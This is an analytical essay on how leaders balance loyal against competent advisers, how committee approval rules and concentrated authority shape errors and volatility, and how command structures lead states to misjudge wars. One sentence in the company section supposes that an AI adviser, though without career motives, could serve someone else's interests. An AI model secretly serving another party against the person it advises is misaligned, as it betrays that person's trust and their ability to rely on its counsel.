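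Mattingly (2022), in *How the Party Commands the Gun*, analyzed 674 senior Chinese military officers from 1978 to 2019. Officers who had served alongside one of the country's top leaders were 19 percentage points more likely to reach the Central Committee than other officers, about 21 percent of whom did. College or academy training was associated with a 13-point difference, and combat experience with a 31-point difference. All three differences remained substantial after he controlled for age, background and other factors. China's leaders evidently want both loyalty and competence in the officer corps, and often get both.

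The balance between loyalty and competence seems to shift when leaders feel threatened. Around the Chinese Communist Party congresses of 1987 and 2012, which coincided with splits in the leadership, 39 percent of the generals on the Central Committee had ties to a top leader, compared with 21 percent at other times. After a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan in the mid-1990s, 23 percent had combat experience, compared with 6 percent at other times. Part of the difference in combat experience may be because few officers who had it remained after the 1990s.

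The finding about domestic threats is also fragile. *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"* (Jetter and Swasito, 2024) reproduced Mattingly's results but found that they changed substantially, even in direction, under other definitions of a domestic threat. The results for foreign threats held up better. Mattingly's *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)* questions the quality of their data and argues that identifying a threat takes detailed knowledge of the case. He may well be right, but there are only two periods of domestic threat, so the result depends heavily on which years count as threatening.

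Career ties are an imperfect measure of loyalty as well. According to the Wilson Center's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, ties to a general on the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces, strongly predicted promotion under Hu Jintao but mattered much less under his successor, Xi Jinping. Corruption cases later revealed that officers had been paying their patrons for promotions. A promotion that looks like a reward for loyalty may therefore have been bought. Selling promotions also puts weaker people in charge, but because they paid, not because they were loyal.

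Military ties, like competence, can make a subordinate dangerous to a leader. *Networks of coercion* (Jost and Mattingly, 2025) maps the ties between civilian leaders and 34,140 Chinese officers from 1927 to 2014. Civilians with strong military ties were more likely to reach the Central Committee but less likely to reach the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top. The disadvantage was greatest for those outside the leader's network. This pattern is consistent with leaders tolerating powerful subordinates at a distance but not as close colleagues. None of these studies measures the quality of advice, and Jost has argued elsewhere that how leaders organize their foreign-policy bureaucracies can itself cause misjudgments.

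### Leaders who get both

*Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2014) describes a case in which leaders avoided the trade-off between loyalty and competence. It examines how the promotion of China's provincial leaders between 1993 and 2009 depended on economic growth in their provinces and their ties to the men who decided on promotions. An increase in growth of one standard deviation raised the chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for unconnected ones, a large difference given that the average chance was only 7 percent. Connections did little for leaders whose provinces grew slowly.

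The researchers suggest that personal ties made these officials loyal, so top politicians could promote able people without fear of being ousted. The pattern was stronger when the official was much younger than the patron and so less of a rival. They also found suggestive evidence that these promotions did not waste talent. Egorov and Sonin cite the study as confirming the trade-off, and it supports the idea that leaders worry about able but disloyal subordinates. But it also implies that a leader with another source of loyalty doesn't have to accept incompetent ones. The study measures performance by official growth figures, which autocracies tend to exaggerate, so Beijing may sometimes have rewarded officials for inflated figures.

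Leaders can also put able people in less threatening jobs. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, propose that economic performance counts for more in promotions at lower levels of China's government than at higher ones. This would give the regime competent local administration while keeping potentially disloyal officials away from the top. Leaders can instead appoint the most competent general but underfund the army, a solution that Egorov and Sonin attribute to a 2015 model by McMahon and Slantchev.

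The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco is a difficult case for the theory that advisers become less competent late in a dictator's rule. He brought in technocrats about two decades after taking power, and their reforms of 1957–59 laid the basis for rapid economic growth. Egorov and Sonin reply that repression had fallen drastically by then. But in their model a leader never loses a reputation for repression, so Franco's earlier record should have kept the stakes high. A better explanation may be that the model is about advisers who know how vulnerable the leader is. An economist who understands exchange rates doesn't necessarily know who is plotting against the dictator, so Franco could appoint able economists and still choose his security chiefs for loyalty.

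### What changes in a company

Several of the model's premises also apply to company founders. A chief financial officer may know before the founder does that a product is failing or that the board is losing patience. If the board dismisses the founder, that officer might get the job. An executive who sees the danger can therefore gain by keeping quiet, as a dictator's adviser can.

However, the stakes are usually much lower for a founder, who typically keeps a fortune after losing the job and can start another company. Excessive caution also hurts a company with strong competitors, because needlessly delaying a product can lose the market. In the model, leaders favor competent advisers more when they have less to lose and when the safe policy hurts them more. The cycle of repression should be even weaker. It depends on winners treating losers worse if the losers were ruthless themselves,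 but a board can do little more than dismiss a founder and perhaps sue, no matter how many rivals the founder has forced out.

A founder can fire a disloyal executive but can't imprison one, and this difference has the opposite effect. If the punishment in the earlier example falls to zero, so that betrayal risks only the wage, the adviser of accuracy 0.9 will betray for about 1.26 wages instead of 1.52. But an able executive who wants a better position can move to a competitor without ousting the founder.

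The trade-off between loyalty and competence should be weaker in companies than in dictatorships, and most founders are probably willing to hire very able people. The trade-off should be stronger when a dismissed founder would lose far more than a job, for instance because a successor would uncover fraud. It could also be stronger for leaders of frontier AI companies. If they believe that their company will shape the future and that nobody else can run it safely, losing control may seem catastrophic to them even if they would remain rich and free. An AI adviser with no career to advance under a successor would have less reason to betray them, though it could serve someone else's interests in other ways.

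Founders whom nobody can remove should have the least reason to fear able advisers. If the chance of danger in the example were 3 percent instead of 30, the adviser with accuracy 0.9 would betray the leader only for more than 8 times his wage. The model therefore predicts that leaders who are powerful but could still fall will prefer loyalty most strongly. A founder with secure voting control can safely hire the best advisers available and still ignore them. Flattery can also mislead a secure founder, since it made the American executives in Park and colleagues' survey overconfident even though nobody was plotting against them. These predictions are extrapolations, because the promotion studies all concern public officials. Researchers could test them by comparing the executives whom founders hire before and after the founders gain protection from dismissal.

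## How the number of independent judgments affects the size of errors

A leader can ignore an adviser, but not someone who must approve the decision. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the effects of this difference, beginning with *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In their models, everyone wants the organization to succeed and nobody lies, so mistakes happen only because people judge imperfectly.

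### What a second judge changes

Suppose that a judge accepts 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones. If two such judges must both approve, they accept 64 percent of the good projects (0.8 × 0.8) and only 4 percent of the bad ones (0.2 × 0.2). If either can approve a project alone, they accept 96 percent of the good projects but also 36 percent of the bad ones. In general, a committee of n members that requires k approvals accepts a project with probability

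Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j)

where p is each member's chance of approving it and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n.

The best rule depends on how much harm a mistake does. The table assumes that half of 100 projects are good and that each good project accepted gains 1. The last two columns give the total result if each accepted bad project loses 1 and if it loses 10.

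| Who must approve | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Total if a bad project loses 1 | Total if a bad project loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 20% | 30 | −60 |
| Either of two | 96% | 36% | 30 | −132 |
| Both of two | 64% | 4% | 30 | 12 |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 10.4% | 39.6 | −7.2 |
| All of three | 51.2% | 0.8% | 25.2 | 21.6 |

When approving a bad project and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, adding a second judge doesn't change the total harm, because it only trades one kind of mistake for the other. A third judge helps because a majority can outvote one person's mistake of either kind. When bad projects are very harmful, it is best to require all three judges to approve. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) proved in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that majority rule is best if members are equally prone to both kinds of mistake and accepting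 every project would break even. If accepting every project would produce a loss, the committee should require more approvals.

All these figures assume that the judges' errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If that were true of real committees, a majority of eleven such judges would decide correctly 98.8 percent of the time. But committee members usually read the same reports and often have similar backgrounds. If two judges rely on the same forecast for half of all projects, and always agree on those, they jointly accept 12 percent of bad projects instead of 4 percent. If they agree on everything, the second judge is useless. Using AI models as judges carries the same risk if they make similar mistakes. A leader who controls what the other members know can therefore reduce a committee to something close to a single judge without taking away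 anyone's vote.

People may also judge differently when they know someone else is checking. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, explains that a manager who can approve a project alone should typically set a stricter standard than one whose approval is only the first of two. Requiring two approvals may therefore stop fewer bad projects than the table suggests, since each manager can reasonably leave some of the checking to the other.

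### The same average with a wider spread

The number of people who decide also affects how much an organization's results vary. *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1991) models managers who choose their successors and assumes that good managers choose better than bad ones.

Suppose that a good manager picks a good successor 80 percent of the time and a bad manager does so 40 percent of the time. In the long run, two-thirds of managers will be good, whether ten managers each choose their own successor or one boss chooses all ten. Both groups will therefore average 6.7 good managers. But the chance of having three or fewer is 2 percent when the managers choose separately and 13 percent when one boss chooses, because a bad boss's poor judgment affects all ten choices. The chance that all ten are good is also higher with one boss, at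 7.2 percent compared with 1.7 percent.

Sah extends this reasoning to governments with an investment analogy. Dividing a fortune among several independent fund managers, instead of giving it all to one, leaves the expected return the same but makes very good and very bad results rarer. The main prediction is that concentrated authority makes results more variable, but not necessarily worse on average. Single cases are therefore poor evidence of how well concentrated authority works. Sah contrasts Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore with Idi Amin's Uganda, and notes that people who credit centralized government for the success of a few developing countries tend to forget how many others were also centralized and did badly.

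The equal average depends on generous assumptions. If each additional good manager contributes less than the one before, a bad group loses more than a good group gains, and the wider spread lowers average output. The model also leaves out the distorted reports and preference for loyal advisers that often come with concentrated authority, both of which would tend to make the leader's decisions worse. However, a society that gives great power to a few people has good reason to choose them carefully. Sah accepts that selection by merit is better than bribery or nepotism, but notes that candidates learn to pass whatever test they face and that nobody can fully foresee which abilities will matter later.

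### Powerful chief executives

Between 1997 and 1999, AT&T's chief executive, C. Michael Armstrong, tried to expand the company into every kind of telecommunications service, mostly by buying other firms. AT&T's president, John Zeglis, had the same information but disagreed with the strategy. Investors welcomed it at first, but by the summer of 2000 it was clearly failing. *Fallible Executives, Centralization of Decision-Making and Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2001) uses this case to show that a chief executive can make a large mistake without selfish motives. If Armstrong had needed Zeglis's consent, AT&T might have avoided the loss, though it would be easy to find company presidents who opposed strategies that later succeeded.

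The three researchers tested the idea more systematically in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005). They studied 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, excluding banks and utilities, over the years 1992 to 1999. They used three signs that a chief executive was powerful:

- The chief executive had founded the company (9 percent of the yearly observations).
- No other executive of the company sat on the board (29 percent).
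- The chief executive was both chairman and president, or was chairman of a company that had no president or chief operating officer (41 percent).

For each company, they estimated how far monthly stock returns strayed from those predicted by the overall market's performance. Returns strayed 18.5 percent further when the founder was in charge and 4.6 percent further when the chief executive was the only insider on the board, after controlling for factors including the company's size, age, debt and industry. Whether the chief executive held several titles made no significant difference. The researchers also measured how much each company's returns varied over the eight years. Returns varied about 22 percent more at founder-led companies, and the other two measures had no clear effect on this variation.

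As the theory predicts, a chief executive's power made virtually no difference to the volatility of stock returns in industries where managers have little freedom, while all three measures went with greater volatility in industries where they have a lot. Whether the chief executive took part in choosing directors didn't matter in any of the tests. One possible reason is that outside directors depend on the chief executive for information about the company, so they aren't very independent judges however they are chosen.

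Adams and colleagues found no evidence that companies with powerful chief executives did worse on average, though an average over eight years could hide harm in particular conditions, such as a downturn. Founder-led companies had higher profits relative to their assets. The companies with the most powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers.

Volatile results might also cause a chief executive to become powerful. After great success a board may let the chief executive do as he likes, and after a disaster it may want one person who can act quickly. In the first of two checks, the researchers looked at which came first. Extremely good or bad returns were more likely in the two years after a chief executive became the only insider on the board, but extreme returns did not make that change more likely. The other two measures of power changed too rarely to show much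 about the order.

Second, they used whether a company's founders had died before 1992 and how many founders it had. Both affect the chance that a founder is chief executive but shouldn't otherwise affect volatility decades later. Using only the differences in founder control that these two facts predict, they found an effect about four times as large as before. That supports their interpretation, but the size of the estimate is a little suspicious. It implies that having a founder in charge nearly doubles an average company's volatility, and companies whose founders are dead probably differ from the rest in ways the controls don't account for.

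Neither check rules out the possibility that founders are bolder than hired managers, which would make their companies more volatile even if they shared power. Whether another executive sits on the board is a closer measure of the number of judges, and its effect is much smaller. Adding one more insider to the discussion seems to reduce volatility slightly, and much of the difference between founders and other chief executives could have other causes. However, the sample may understate the true effects because it lacks companies that failed badly before 1998.

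### Leaders who died in office

A national leader's effect on economic growth is hard to measure because economic conditions also affect who holds power and for how long. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. If leaders make no difference, the change in a country's growth from the five years before a death to the five years after should be no larger than its usual fluctuations.

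When national leaders died, the variance of changes in economic growth was 31 percent greater than normal, which implies that a leader who is better by one standard deviation adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. For autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, enough to make an economy over a fifth larger after ten years. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Among autocrats, the effects were particularly strong in countries without political parties or without a legislature. In China, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards.

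Growth was about as likely to fall after a leader's death as to rise, and the average change was close to zero. The study is therefore evidence about how much growth varies. It can't show whether autocracies do worse on average, since another autocrat often succeeds the one who died. It also can't separate the effect of how many people share decisions from the effects of other differences between regimes, such as how they select their leaders. But it avoids the main problem with the company study, because nobody chose when these leaders would die.

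Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' effects on growth by comparing growth under each leader with growth under the country's other leaders, adjusting for how noisy the figures were. They could distinguish the effect from zero for only about 45 of the roughly 650 leaders who had governed for at least three years. In their simulations, judging leaders by average growth during their time in office produced errors more than twice as large as assuming that all leaders were equally good.

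Easterly and Pennings agree with Jones and Olken that the quality of leaders varies more in autocracies. But growth in autocracies also fluctuates more for other reasons, so autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to stand out in the growth figures. This makes errors harder to correct. A country under one-person rule depends heavily on that person's judgment, but a party or an army that wanted to remove only bad leaders would often be guessing, because even years of growth figures may not be enough to tell whether a leader's judgment is good.

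The broader pattern also fits Sah's prediction. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth rates vary more in autocracies than in democracies, both between countries and within the same country over time. The fastest and the slowest growing countries were both more likely to be autocracies. Autocracies differ from democracies in many other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from leaders' deaths. False statistics probably don't explain the pattern, because autocracies seem to exaggerate growth most when it is low, which would make it look steadier than it is.

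### Failures that cannot be undone

Variable results are more dangerous when an organization cannot recover from some failures, because good years cannot make up for them. Suppose an organization makes 50 major decisions, each with a 1 percent chance of an irreversible failure. It has a 61 percent chance of avoiding such a failure in all 50 (0.99^50). If the risk is 3 percent per decision, the chance falls to 22 percent.

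A second judge can make a difference of this size. Suppose one proposal in twenty would be fatal if accepted. A single judge who accepts 20 percent of bad proposals runs a 1 percent risk with each decision. If a second independent judge must also agree, the risk falls to 0.2 percent, and the chance of surviving 50 decisions rises to 90 percent. A leader whose subordinates hide the danger might accept 60 percent of fatal proposals, which gives the 3 percent risk. These figures assume that fatal proposals are as easy to recognize as other bad ones. Both judges could easily miss a danger that nobody has seen before.

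Some failures do lasting damage without being fatal. Sah gives the example of a country that loses its credit rating. Borrowing becomes very expensive for years, and existing projects stop. One bad dictator can quickly push a country below such a threshold, and better successors may be unable to repair the damage for a long time. In that case the average result under concentrated authority gets worse over time, even if leaders are no worse on average than the people who would otherwise share power.

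How much variability is acceptable also depends on who bears the losses. Shareholders can own many companies, so they may reasonably accept a few disasters in exchange for one spectacular success. Citizens can't spread their risk this way because they have only one national government. If a frontier AI company published the weights of a dangerous model, most of the people harmed would probably never have held its shares. A board that represents diversified investors might therefore tolerate more risk than the public would.

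### What extra judges cost

Requiring more approvals also stops good projects. If five of the judges in the example must all agree, they accept fewer than one bad project in 3,000 but only a third of the good ones. Sah expects this to especially harm new ideas, because people struggle to explain unfamiliar projects to each other and are likely to reject them. If the engineering, marketing and finance departments can each veto a proposal, very few innovations may be approved, and inventors may then stop proposing them.

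His examples show that a single decision-maker can have the same effect. When photocopying became feasible, almost every major office equipment company failed to see its potential, and Xerox was the exception. If one company had controlled the whole industry, the idea would probably have died. Two journals rejected the famous paper on option pricing by the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes before one of the journals reversed its decision. In both cases, it helped that any of several organizations could accept the idea without the others' approval. Spreading authority this way encourages new ideas, unlike giving each organization a veto, which discourages them.

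Coordination also takes time. Each person may have to wait for the others to decide, and the delay does more harm when circumstances are changing quickly. A leader who can act alone has an advantage in an emergency if he recognizes that it is an emergency.

Groups don't always moderate their members. Adams and colleagues cite experiments in which a group's decision was close to the average of its members' prior opinions. But they also cite research on group polarization, in which discussion makes people who already lean one way more extreme, and on groupthink, in which members keep their doubts to themselves because they want to agree. Members who influence each other before they vote are no longer independent judges, so a committee that wants the benefit of several opinions should probably collect them before the discussion starts.

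An organization can use different rules for different decisions. Suppose that three officials, judging independently, each recognize a dangerous product 80 percent of the time and mistake a safe one for dangerous 20 percent of the time. If all three must agree to withdraw a product, they will withdraw only 51 percent of the dangerous ones. If any one of them can order it, they will withdraw 99 percent of the dangerous ones, but also 49 percent of the safe ones. Withdrawing that many safe products does a lot of harm if they are hard to bring back, but much less if the company can restore them the next day.

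## How command structures lead states to misjudge wars

A government cannot quickly reverse a decision to go to war, so the reasoning about committees implies that it should require several independent approvals before starting one. In most states, however, one leader makes the final decision and everyone else only advises. *Bureaucracies at War* (Jost, 2024) examines why some leaders judge these decisions better than others. Jost, a political scientist, calculates that states failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the international crises they started after the Second World War. In many of the cases he studied, officials had information that could have warned the leader.

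### Three ways to arrange advice

Jost sorts governments by how easily diplomats, defense officials and intelligence officers can get information to the leader, and by how easily they can see and challenge each other's information. In an integrated system, they can do both. In a siloed one, each agency reports to the leader but knows little of what the others report. In a fragmented one, the leader decides largely without the agencies. Jost also describes a fourth, "dictatorial" type, but Mastro notes in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2025) that this type is rare and that Jost spends little time on it.

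Pakistan's war with India in 1999 shows how silos can mislead a leader. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved an attempt to seize the Kargil heights in Kashmir, expecting other countries to react mildly. Pakistani diplomats knew this was unlikely. Soldiers and diplomats could both reach Sharif regularly through a cabinet committee, but below that level they had few ways to share information with each other. Sharif therefore heard the military's case without the scrutiny the diplomats could have given it.

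Leaders need advisers with different knowledge and outlooks, not just more advisers. Diplomats know more about an opponent's resolve, while defense officials know more about the forces on each side. Foreign ministries tend to attract and train people who look for compromises, and defense ministries tend to attract and train people who expect violence. The two groups are therefore less likely to make the same mistakes, and each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument.

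Fragmentation causes a different problem because officials who cannot affect decisions have little reason to collect information or risk offending the leader. In ChinaTalk's interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost explains that such officials try to find out what the leader believes and then look for evidence to confirm it. If they can't, they write something bland enough to be safe whatever happens. A shrewd leader would discount these reports, but Jost argues that people don't discount them enough because they enjoy hearing that they are right.

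### Why leaders choose to know less

The central trade-off in Jost's theory is that the arrangements that inform a leader best also give officials the most power to punish the leader. Well-informed officials can leak, criticize a policy in front of legislators or, in some countries, organize a coup. The trade-off resembles the choice between loyal and competent advisers, but it concerns what advisers may know and whom they may tell, regardless of who they are.

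Jost expects leaders to choose an integrated arrangement only when they don't feel threatened by their officials. Threatened leaders who care mostly about domestic policy tend to shut the agencies out. If they also face serious foreign dangers, they need the agencies' information and are more likely to accept a siloed arrangement. A chief executive who hears separately from the product, security and safety teams also has a siloed arrangement, and might keep it because a united staff could take its objections to the board.

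Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their country's arrangement from one type to another. Most of them did so years after taking office, and over a third did so more than once. A leader's personality and whether the country is a democracy or a dictatorship therefore cannot fully explain which arrangement it has.

### Mao in 1962 and 1969

China under Mao is a useful comparison because its command structure changed while the leader and ruling party stayed the same. In the spring of 1962, Chiang Kai-shek, whose Nationalist government had retreated to Taiwan, thought China's economic collapse gave him a last good chance to invade the mainland. Mao learned of this through intelligence and called a series of meetings in which military officers and diplomats spoke fairly candidly. Foreign Minister Chen Yi suspected that Chiang was acting without the United States, which had a treaty right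 to veto major operations.

China mobilized its troops openly and asked American diplomats in Warsaw about their government's intentions. President Kennedy personally approved the reply, which made clear that the United States was not behind the plan. The Chinese cable reporting the reply went to the senior party leaders, the military commission, the foreign ministry and the intelligence agency. Mao had used force in earlier crises over the Taiwan Strait, but this time he did not.

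By 1969 the Cultural Revolution had broken most of these connections. Mao feared that the party would abandon the revolution after his death, and he attacked officials he thought insufficiently revolutionary. He also feared Soviet military action and believed that striking first would make the Soviets back down. In March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on the border. The Soviet Union escalated there, opened another front farther west by August, and was making veiled nuclear threats by the fall. Soviet records from before March show no sign of a planned attack, so Jost concludes that Mao created the danger he feared. Chinese diplomats had quietly questioned how serious the Soviet threat was, but they no longer had a good way to tell Mao.

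Factors other than command structure could also have affected the outcome. In 1962 Mao was responding to Chiang's plan, and the United States could restrain Chiang by refusing to help. The recent failure of the Great Leap Forward may also have made Mao more cautious, as Jost's interviewer suggests. Trust may have mattered as much as the rules, since China's first two foreign ministers were veteran revolutionaries.

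The arrangement that Jost calls integrated also existed during the famine, when local officials hid the true harvest from Beijing. The difference may be that diplomats who reported what the Americans had said, unlike the local officials, were not reporting on their own performance. Good communication between top agencies doesn't correct a false figure that all of them have received from below.

### Vietnam and Iraq

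Democratic leaders can also cut themselves off from their own officials. President Eisenhower had relied on the National Security Council to bring American agencies together. Lyndon Johnson, who became president after Kennedy's assassination in 1963, distrusted many of the officials he inherited and cared most about civil rights and his domestic social programs. He believed council meetings leaked, so he moved important discussions to a small "Tuesday Luncheon".

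In 1964 several officials had deep doubts about escalating the war in Vietnam, including George Ball at the State Department and Chester Cooper on the National Security Council staff. In repeated war games, escalation also failed to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Johnson escalated in 1965, relying mainly on his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara. Tyler Jost argues that Ball had minimal influence that spring, though he is often said to have had a real hearing. The war turned out badly even for Johnson's own political aims, and he decided not to run again in 1968.

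It is less clear that a better arrangement would have stopped him. Mastro objects that Jost treats officials' information as clearer than it was, since agencies, and even people within the same agency, often interpret the same evidence differently. Ball's doubts look like knowledge now partly because events proved him right. Leaders also tend to interpret new information to fit what they already believe. Mastro cites research finding that leaders give particular weight to vivid personal impressions, such as those from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence agencies focus on the indicators they specialize in, such as an opponent's military capabilities.

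The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is even harder to explain by poor communication between agencies. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly assessed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. The agencies had shared their information, and most of them still made the same mistake. Iraq's leaders also misread the United States, according to a War on the Rocks review of a history by Steve Coll that draws on captured Iraqi recordings and minutes.

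The US government also dismissed a warning about the occupation of Iraq. In February 2003 the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told Congress that the occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The deputy defense secretary publicly rejected the estimate within days. An integrated arrangement gives little protection against errors that most agencies share, or against leaders who hear a warning and dismiss it.

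### The record of 152 countries

Jost also recorded how 152 countries arranged security advice between 1946 and 2015. In his statistical analysis, a state miscalculates if it starts an international crisis and then fails to achieve its main strategic goals. States with integrated arrangements were significantly less likely to do this than states with siloed or fragmented ones. Mastro thinks the most important result is that how a state arranges advice predicts its crisis decisions better than whether it is a democracy.

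Outcomes are an imperfect measure of judgment. As Jost points out, a sensible decision can turn out badly, and someone who keeps taking bets with a 5 percent chance of success will occasionally win. Luck should mostly cancel out over many crises, but a leader's aims are also hard to know. In 1979 Deng Xiaoping invaded Vietnam to "teach a lesson", but the Chinese army's heavy casualties and slow advance exposed its weakness. Some historians think Deng also wanted to justify reforming the army or to show that he controlled it, in which case the war partly succeeded. Jost replies that the main evidence for the reform motive is a speech Deng gave near the end of the war, when he needed to explain a failure.

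It is also hard to show that the arrangement causes the failures, because leaders choose both their arrangement and their wars. A leader who expects to be overthrown may shut officials out because he fears them, and start a risky war because victory might save him. Fragmentation and failure would then occur together even if better advice would not have prevented the failure. Alliances could have a similar effect, because allies of the United States are more likely to have integrated arrangements, and a powerful ally also helps a state get its way in a crisis.

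Comparing decisions within one country reduces these problems, but Mao's break with his officials was part of an upheaval that changed much else. Jost's 17 case studies also come from only four countries. Classifying the cases also requires judgment. Jost treats Johnson's arrangement as unusually fragmented for a stable democracy, while Mastro describes the Tuesday lunches as "siloed".

### Leaders who survive defeat

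The political scientist Jessica Weeks explains failed wars mainly by accountability. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), she classifies dictatorships by whether other members of the elite can remove the leader and whether civilians or soldiers are in charge.

| Type | Leader | Who can remove the leader | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian | Civilian elite | North Vietnam |
| Junta | Military officer | Other officers | Argentina in the early 1980s |
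| Boss | Civilian | Nobody, in practice | Iraq under Saddam Hussein |
| Strongman | Military officer | Nobody, in practice | Egypt under Nasser |

*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, summarizes her results. Bosses and strongmen, who lead personalist regimes, start significantly more military disputes than democracies and machines do. They are significantly more likely to lose wars and far more likely to stay in office afterwards. Machines closely resemble democracies. Juntas start more disputes than machines or democracies but do not lose significantly more often.

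According to Koning's *Why Putin is Losing* (2022), which uses Weeks's data for 1921 to 2007, personalist dictators lost 56 to 73 percent of the wars they started, while democracies and other dictatorships lost 26 to 28 percent. The reviewers describe a gap in the same direction. But these percentages are imprecise because wars between states are rare. For example, if a group of leaders lost 12 of 20 wars, their underlying rate of defeat could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent.

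One leader can lose more of his wars than another without judging his chances any worse. In Weeks's theory, leaders differ in how much they value victory, how much they want to avoid fighting and defeat, and how they estimate their chances. Only the last is clearly a matter of error. Suppose that leaders get opportunities for war with every chance of victory from 0 to 100 percent, all equally common, and always judge the chance correctly. A leader who would suffer as much from defeat as he would gain from victory fights whenever he is more likely to win than lose, and loses 25 percent of his wars. A leader who would suffer three times as much from defeat as he would gain from victory needs a 75 percent chance, so he starts half as many wars and loses only 12.5 percent of them.

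Risk-taking alone does not easily explain a loss rate above 50 percent, though. In this example, even a leader who took every opportunity would lose only half the time. If the figures for personalist dictators are right, those leaders either accept unusually poor odds or overestimate their chances.

One of the reviewers, Alexander Downes, argues that Weeks's categories leave out civilian governments that cannot control their armies. In 1931 Japan's Kwantung Army started a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders. The Japanese military could bring down a government by withdrawing the army or navy minister. Before Egypt's disastrous war with Israel in 1967, the military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, sent troops into the Sinai without consulting President Nasser. Egypt's intelligence agencies, which Amer controlled, were so busy spying on Nasser and his allies that they learned little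 about the Israeli military. Weeks classifies Nasser as an unconstrained strongman, but he seems to have had less control over the path to war than such a leader would have.

Another reviewer, Hein Goemans, points out that people who can remove a leader may also make war more likely. A leader about to lose office has little more to fear from defeat, and a victory might save him. Accountability also gives leaders a strong reason to avoid failure without guaranteeing that they have the information to tell which policies will fail. Weeks treats the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev as a machine, yet Jost describes how its foreign ministry and its intelligence agency, the KGB, had no seats on the main advisory bodies for much of that period.

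### How Iraq's army improved

Leaders can misjudge their own army as well as the enemy's. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) attributes how well authoritarian armies fight to four practices: how they promote officers, train, arrange command and manage information. Rulers who fear a coup often replace able officers with loyal ones and allow little realistic training. They also divide their forces into separate organizations and stop officers in neighboring units from communicating. These measures make a coup harder to organize, but they also make the army worse at fighting wars. Jost adds that they can keep the ruler from noticing how weak the army has become, which may be why such regimes still start wars.

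Talmadge compares North and South Vietnam between 1963 and 1975, and Iran and Iraq during their war of 1980 to 1988. She argues that regimes facing serious coup threats tend to waste their military power, while those without such threats and with ambitious aims abroad tend to adopt effective practices. These practices can differ between units of one army and change over time. Two pairs of countries are too few to establish how common this pattern is, but they show that authoritarian rule alone doesn't determine how well an army fights.

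Iraq changed its practices during the war. Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 but had lost most of his gains by mid-1982. In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, at Iraq's southern tip. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, uses declassified documents to argue that Saddam significantly altered all four practices after his view of the threats he faced changed. He gave his generals more freedom to run the war. In April 1988 Iraqi troops retook Faw in about two days, and after several more Iraqi victories Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer. Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq used chemical weapons heavily, so the reforms probably don't fully explain the outcome.

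A dictator can therefore correct a serious error without losing power. But Saddam's correction took years and followed losses of territory that no subordinate could hide. It also affected how Iraq fought more than how he decided whether to fight, and he invaded Kuwait two years after the ceasefire. Talmadge attributes the Iraqi army's poor performance in 1991 and 2003 partly to further changes in Saddam's perception of threats and in the same four practices. The correction lasted only while he thought he needed a capable army more than one that posed no threat to him.

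### Mission command and its limits

Many armies try to correct errors at lower levels by letting subordinates make more decisions. Under mission command, a superior sets the aim and explains its purpose, and subordinates choose the means. A colonel might order a captain to keep the enemy from crossing a river before nightfall, without saying where to put the guns. If the captain finds the main bridge already destroyed, she can move to the next crossing without asking. Under detailed orders, her question might have to go up through three headquarters and the answer back down. If each headquarters takes 20 minutes to pass on a message, the exchange takes two hours, and the enemy may have crossed by then.

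Historians usually trace mission command to the Prussian army of the nineteenth century, and the US Army now teaches it as doctrine. The argument for delegating this way is that the person who first sees a plan failing can also change it, so the decision doesn't depend on information being passed accurately through a chain of reports. Evidence from battle is harder to interpret, because armies that delegate well often also train hard and promote on merit. Talmadge's comparisons support these practices as a group, but they can't show how much delegation contributes by itself.

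Delegation can go badly wrong when nobody checks whether the means still serve the aim. Before the First World War, Germany's government wanted to keep Britain out of any European war, but the army's plan required an attack through neutral Belgium, which made Britain very likely to fight. Civilian leaders had almost no role in military planning, and Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow thought that diplomacy had to adjust to the plan. The Kwantung Army went further and chose its own aim. Mission command gives subordinates freedom over the means only, so a superior must keep control of the aim and be able to stop subordinates who abandon it.

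States deliberately keep central control where one unauthorized act could be catastrophic. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, coded locks protect many of them, and no missile officer can launch alone. If 100 officers could each launch a weapon alone, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful launch over 50 years would be 39 percent.

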